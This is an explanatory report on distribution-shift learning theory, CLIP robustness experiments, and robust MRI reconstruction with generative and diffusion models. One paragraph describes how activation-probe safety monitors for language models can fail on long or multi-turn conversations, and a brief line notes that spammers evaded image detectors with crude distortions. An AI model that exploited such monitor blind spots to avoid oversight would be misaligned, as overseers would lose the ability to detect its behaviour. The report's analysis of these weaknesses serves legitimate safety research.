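λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

If λ_train and opt are both 1% and η is 5%, the middle term alone is 40%. Raising η to 14% lowers it to about 14%. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because in certain simple cases either the error or the rejection rate must be on the order of √λ_train, which is 10% here.

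### Dropping opt from the bound

In TDS learning, where the learner accepts or rejects the whole test distribution, the bound λ + opt + ε counts training error twice, since λ already includes the training error of f*. If the training and test distributions are identical, λ is 2·opt and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε, whereas ordinary agnostic learning achieves opt + ε.

Stavropoulos removed the extra term in November 2026 with a condition called shift multiaccuracy. It requires that, for every rule f in the class,

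disagreement of h and f on test inputs ≤ training error of f + ε.

This involves no test labels. Applied to f*, it implies that h and f* disagree on at most a fraction λ_train + ε of the test inputs. Since f* is wrong on a fraction λ_test of them, the test error of h is at most λ_test + λ_train + ε, which equals λ + ε. With λ = 0.03, opt = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee improves from 0.06 to 0.04.

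Blanc's work on corrupted data used a similar idea, a randomized classifier that stays close to every candidate rule at once. Stavropoulos finds such a classifier by training with an existing algorithm from fairness research, then runs the Chow tester as before. The new bound still contains λ, so a clinic that receives it can't tell whether its own figure is 0.04 or 0.4.

The stricter definition also made it possible to prove that the problem is hard. Stavropoulos showed that learning halfspaces with bell-curve training inputs takes time at least d to a power proportional to 1/ε, while the best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²). With d = 100 measurements and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the lower bound is 10²⁰ steps and the best known algorithm takes 10²⁰⁰. The lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, such as gradient descent and moment matching, which use the data only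 through approximate averages.

### Robustness measured on image models

Researchers who train large models usually measure robustness instead of proving it. Much of the evidence on image-text models comes from the University of Washington, an IFML partner, and concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. CLIP lost only 6 points on the same test.

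In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated why CLIP is robust to differences between training and test data. Because more accurate models also tend to do better on shifted data, they measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on these captions and another on the usual class labels. With the same images, the model trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

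Training on data from more sources doesn't always make a model more robust, however. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code, to compare six collections of captioned images. Models trained on stock photographs from Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on images from Reddit were the most robust to odd backgrounds and viewpoints. A model trained on an equal mixture of two other collections was less robust than one trained on the better of the two, even when the mixture had twice as many images.

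These experiments are now dated, and most used no more than 15 million images. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark, addressed the same question by fixing the training code and asking entrants to choose the data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites later work that strengthened the data-based explanation by finding that performance on the pretraining set also predicts performance under shift. None of this work shows how a model will perform under an untested shift. The TDS and PQ theorems hold for every test distribution, but only for much simpler models.

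### Shifts that the theorems leave out

IFML seems to have published little on tiny adversarial changes, such as altering a few pixels so that a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) belongs to a separate literature on that problem. PQ learning allows such inputs but may reject them, whereas researchers on that problem usually aim to label them correctly. Real attackers needn't be subtle, though. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which spammers got explicit images past detectors by adding obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle.

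IFML also seems to have produced little work in 2025 and 2026 on language models under distribution shift. Other researchers describe a problem that fits the theorems poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new dialects, laws, software tools and styles of attack among the things that can change, and recommends continuous monitoring because such changes keep occurring. A TDS learner certifies only the distribution it has sampled, so a user would have to repeat the test as the inputs change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that some of what changes never appears in the text. For example, a nurse and a worried teenager may ask about drug doses in exactly the same words.

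Distribution shift matters for AI safety partly because safety monitors are trained models. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that these probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, shifts that are also difficult for language models. A probe that worked on short prompts may fail to detect the same behaviour in a long conversation.

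There is evidence for Klivans's concern about predicting disease across patient populations. Klivans and colleagues cite detectors of skin cancer and pneumonia that failed to generalize. PQ learning suits some of these cases. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 would have no examples of COVID-19, but it could abstain if a cluster of unusual scans suddenly appeared. Abstaining can cause harm if it mostly affects one group of patients, and Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data in such cases.

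The most serious gap in the guarantee concerns changes in the labelling rule. Suppose new medical guidelines lower the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, so that 15% of patients get a different diagnosis while their measurements stay the same. The training and test marginals are identical, so by completeness, a TDS learner must accept. No rule can match both the old and the new diagnosis of those patients, so λ is at least 0.15. The theorem still holds, but the learner gives no warning. More unlabelled data wouldn't reveal the problem, but new diagnoses would, because a model that was almost perfect under the old guidelines would get about 15 of every 100 patients wrong under the new ones.

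## Can images be reconstructed reliably when the measurements change?

The theorems on distribution shift assume that nobody knows how the data will change. In medical imaging, the change is known because operators choose the scanner settings, and IFML researchers have used this to build reconstruction methods that need no retraining when the settings change. These methods did well in tests on stored scans. But they rely on a learned model of what images look like, which can add false detail where measurements are missing.

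### Filling in what the instrument did not measure

In an inverse problem, the goal is to recover an unknown signal x from measurements y = Ax + noise, where the matrix A describes the instrument. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. With only 1,000 measurements, infinitely many images fit the data, so recovering the right one requires further information about x. Researchers in classical compressed sensing, the study of such problems, often assume that x is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero in some suitable representation.

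*Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) replaced the usual assumption of sparsity with a generative model, a neural network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). Given measurements y and a measurement matrix A, the method searches for the z that minimizes ‖AG(z) − y‖² and returns G(z). It matched the Lasso's accuracy with five to ten times fewer measurements.

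Suppose an image has two pixels, and in every realistic image the second is four times as bright as the first, so G(z) = (z, 4z). The instrument measures only the sum of the two and reads 10. Many pairs of numbers add up to 10, but only (2, 8) is realistic.

### When some measurements are wrong

Now suppose the instrument repeats the measurement five times and returns 10, 10, 10, 10 and 110. The squared-error fit matches the average reading, 30, which gives z = 6 and the image (6, 24). One bad reading has tripled the brightness, yet the image still looks realistic. In *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, an IFML-funded paper co-written by Caramanis, Jalal, Dimakis and colleagues (2020) warn that a good generator produces convincing images even when they are wrong. When the Lasso fails, it typically returns a signal that isn't sparse, which makes the failure easier to detect.

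Their remedy is a median-of-means objective. It splits the measurements into batches, computes the average squared error ℓⱼ(z) on each batch j, and solves

min over z, max over z′, of the median over j of [ℓⱼ(z) − ℓⱼ(z′)].

Here z′ is an alternative to z, and z scores well only if no alternative fits a typical batch much better. In the two-pixel example with one measurement per batch, z′ = 2 fits four of the five batches better than z = 6 does, so the median rules out z = 6. With 1,000 measurements in 100 batches, 20 bad measurements can corrupt at most 20 batches, too few to control the median. The algorithm repeatedly finds the batch with the median difference, then adjusts z to reduce that difference and z′ to increase it.

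If the corrupted fraction is below some small constant, the squared distance between the reconstruction and the true image is at most c(σ² + τ), where σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise, τ is how far the search stops short of the best possible value, and c is a constant. For a generator with k inputs, d layers and n outputs, the required number of measurements grows as k·d·log n, which matches the 2017 method's requirement on clean data up to a constant. The adversary may alter both y and A, but it is weaker than under bounded contamination because the bad measurements arrive at random and it can't choose which clean ones to replace. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good z, although it did in the experiments.

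Jalal and colleagues tested the method on faces, using 1,000 measurements, 20 of them corrupted. The squared-error fit returned the same wrong face for every true face. Minimizing absolute errors also produced faces of the wrong people, and trimming, the idea behind Sanghavi's method for bad training data, succeeded only occasionally. Median-of-means came much closer to the true faces. But the generator had produced those true faces, so it could represent them exactly, which it can't do for most real photographs. When the measurements were clean and well behaved, the squared-error fit was more accurate than median-of-means.

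### Separating the scanner from the anatomy

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies instead of pixels. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes in an image and high frequencies carry the fine detail. Measuring them all takes a long time, so operators skip some. If the scanner measures a quarter of them, the acceleration factor R is 4. Each of the scanner's receiver coils supplies measurements

y = PFSx + noise,

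where S describes how strongly the coil picks up each part of the body, F is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into frequencies, and P selects the frequencies that the scanner measures.

An end-to-end network learns to turn measurements directly into an image, usually for one kind of P. Skipped frequencies leave artifacts such as ghostly copies of the anatomy, and the network learns to remove the artifacts that its training pattern produces. If a scan skips rows of frequencies instead of the columns skipped in training, different artifacts appear, and the network may not remove them.

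Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, also with IFML funding, trained a network on images alone. They used 14,539 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection from New York University. From noisy versions of these images, the network learned the score s(x), which is the direction in which an image x becomes more probable most quickly. To reconstruct a scan, the algorithm starts from random noise and repeats the update

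x ← x + η[s(x) + Aᴴ(y − Ax)/(σ² + γ²)] + √(2η) · fresh noise.

The score pulls the image towards realistic anatomy. The next term pulls it towards agreement with the measurements, using Aᴴ to convert a mismatch in frequencies into a correction to the pixels. The step size is η, and γ shrinks towards zero, so the measurements count for more as the image becomes clearer. Only the measurement term contains A, so a new scan pattern requires a new A but no retraining. *Optimizing Sampling Patterns for Compressed Sensing MRI with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that patterns optimized for use with such a model gave better images than standard ones across several body parts and acceleration rates.

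When a patient moves during a scan, Tamir and his co-workers treat the movement as another unknown and sample the image and the movement together. Klivans and colleagues illustrate this with a healthy volunteer who moved during a brain scan. The method removed artifacts near the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, but one volunteer is little evidence of how often it would work. They also report that Tamir's team made scans 4 to 12 times faster while keeping image quality high. This shortens the time in the scanner but not the computation afterwards, which took 16 minutes on a graphics card for one high-resolution brain scan in the 2021 paper. End-to-end networks need seconds at most.

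### Why draw an image at random?

The fresh noise makes the algorithm perform posterior sampling, which means it draws an image at random in proportion to its probability given the measurements. Without the noise, the update would move towards the most likely image. Klivans and colleagues explain the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Always guessing heads gives the most correct guesses but turns the 60% bias into 100%, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses keeps the bias at 60%.

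The same thing happened with PULSE, a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs of faces. In 2020 it turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a face with white features. Many researchers blamed the training photographs, which showed mostly white people. Dimakis's team found that the algorithm also contributed, because choosing the most likely face amplifies any imbalance in the data. Posterior sampling doesn't correct such an imbalance, and Jalal and colleagues caution that the quality of their MRI reconstructions might vary with a patient's race or gender.

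Sampling can also be less accurate in individual cases. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who randomly guesses heads with 60% probability is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Jalal and colleagues proved a limit on this loss of accuracy. If any method gets within ε of the true image 95% of the time, posterior sampling gets within 2ε at least 90% of the time. This is because the true image and the sampled image have the same distribution given the measurements, so the other method's output is within ε of each of them 95% of the time, and within ε of both at least 90% of the time.

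That theorem covers any instrument but assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. A second theorem allows the model to be badly wrong. If the model gives images like the true ones a total probability of only one in a million, the number of additional measurements needed is proportional to the logarithm of a million, about 14. But this result requires random Gaussian measurements, and the researchers show that it fails in general for the Fourier measurements that MRI uses. Both theorems also assume exact draws from the posterior, which the update rule only approximates. In 2025, IFML was still funding theory on how to draw such samples, including *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*.

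### Tests on unfamiliar scans

The case for robustness in MRI therefore depends on experiments. Jalal and colleagues compared their sampler with two end-to-end networks (E2E-VarNet and MoDL), a network fitted from scratch to each scan (ConvDecoder), and a classical sparsity method. They tuned every method on brain scans and trained the end-to-end networks on evenly spaced vertical lines of frequencies.

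| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Brain, same pattern, R = 3 and 6 | End-to-end networks better on one quality score (SSIM), sampler better on another (PSNR) |
| Brain, horizontal lines | Artifacts from E2E-VarNet; sampler kept its accuracy, and MoDL did better than E2E-VarNet |
| Abdomen | Severe losses for E2E-VarNet and ConvDecoder; sampler, MoDL and the sparsity method remained competitive |
| Knee | Hardest shift for every method; sampler best at R = 2 and 4 |
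| Knee with the signal from fat suppressed | Sampler not the best numerically |
| Knee, three-dimensional scans | No statistical difference between sampler, MoDL and the sparsity method |

The sampler was the most consistent method, but MoDL, an end-to-end network, often came close. E2E-VarNet did badly partly because it estimates the coils' sensitivities with another network, which must also work under the new conditions. The researchers simulated faster scans by discarding measurements from complete scans, which they note may not reproduce what a real scan in the horizontal direction would record.

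Outside researchers had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Jalal and colleagues report that *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found that all the methods it studied performed much worse when the body part changed, because the scan settings change with it. That study came before the first score-based model for MRI, so it doesn't show how the sampler would have performed in its tests. Evidence on smaller disturbances was mixed. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites several studies that found deep networks resilient to noise and others that found them unstable, including one in which tiny, almost undetectable changes could cause severe artifacts.

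### Learning from images that are never clean

The sampler learned from complete scans, which are slow and expensive to collect. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) describes a circular problem in which reconstruction needs a model trained on clean images, but researchers can't get clean images without reconstruction.

*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train a diffusion model on incomplete images. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, so training one means teaching a network to predict a clean image from a noisy one. Suppose every training photograph has lost 80% of its pixels. The researchers hide a tenth of the surviving pixels, so the network receives 18% of the image, and they score its prediction on the full 20%. The network's input doesn't distinguish the pixels they hid from those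 already missing, so it has to predict all of them well. Daras and colleagues proved that the best possible network predicts the average of all clean images consistent with its input. The proof requires every pixel missing from the input to have some chance of being scored, so the network would learn nothing about a corner that was missing from every photograph.

Image quality still falls as corruption increases. The usual measure is FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On celebrity faces, FID rose from 3.3 with complete images to 11.2 with 80% of the pixels missing and 25.5 with 90% missing. But corruption also reduced copying. After ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 faces, an existing image generator often produced near-copies of them. When the researchers deleted 80% of the pixels first, they saw no near-copies, though this does not formally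 guarantee privacy. They also fine-tuned the generator on 155 MRI images of brain tumours, each with a quarter of the picture hidden, and it produced complete-looking scans.

*Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) trained MRI models on incomplete scans, with acceleration factors from 2 to 8. At high acceleration, these models reconstructed images better than models trained on complete scans.

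The original method requires information about how each image was damaged. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), whose acknowledgments don't name IFML, removed that requirement. With enough noise added, a blurred photograph and a sharp one look alike, so the blurred one can safely be used to train the model to remove heavy noise. A classifier determines how much noise is enough. For light noise, only small patches of the image matter, so pictures of cats can help train a model that generates pictures of dogs.

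In one test, 90% of the images in CIFAR-10 were heavily blurred. Training on only the clean 10% gave an FID of 8.8, training on all the images equally gave 45.3, and the new method gave 6.2. The method works less well for fog, colour shifts and missing regions, which remain visible under much heavier noise.

Two papers extend the approach. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) uses a trained model to clean up its own training set and then trains a new model on the result. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to text and proteins. It adds noise to text by hiding words, but a single remaining technical term can reveal a text's subject, so heavy noise doesn't make two subjects look alike. The method therefore uses data from other sources only under light noise. With 197 examples from one protein family, it nearly doubled the share of generated proteins that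 were new, able to fold and members of the family, compared with standard fine-tuning. None of these authors is at UT Austin.

### Invented anatomy

A learned image model can add plausible anatomy that the patient doesn't have or omit a real lesion. If the scanner can't detect a pattern v, then Av = 0, and the images x and x + v produce identical measurements. The choice between them then depends only on which image is more probable under the model, whatever algorithm does the reconstruction.

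Drawing many samples can expose some of this ambiguity. Jalal and colleagues made 48 reconstructions of a knee with torn cartilage (the meniscus) from a quarter of the usual measurements. The reconstructions varied most where their average had the largest errors. They all showed the tear clearly, even though the model had been trained only on brain images, so the measurements evidently contained enough information about the tear in this case.

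A rarer or fainter feature might be reconstructed less reliably. Suppose that, given the measurements, there is a 2% chance that a patient has a small lesion. A single reconstruction will probably omit it, and there is a 38% chance that all 48 will. These figures also assume that the model's probabilities are right. If its training data included no such lesions and it assigns them almost no probability, every sample may show healthy tissue, and the agreement between samples will look like certainty. An error in A, such as movement that the algorithm doesn't model, can distort all the samples in the same way.

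There is little clinical evidence. For the 2021 paper, two radiologists and a neuroimaging researcher, none involved in the work, blindly ranked reconstructions by three methods. Each expert judged ten scans per body part at R = 3, with the complete scan for reference. On knees, the sampler's average rank was 1.17, against 1.87 for MoDL and 2.97 for ConvDecoder. On abdomens and brains, the differences were not statistically significant. The experts judged image quality and did not make diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the sampler removes signs of disease or adds false ones. Jalal and colleagues called the study preliminary and said that clinical use would require a rigorous evaluation, which IFML does not seem to have published since.
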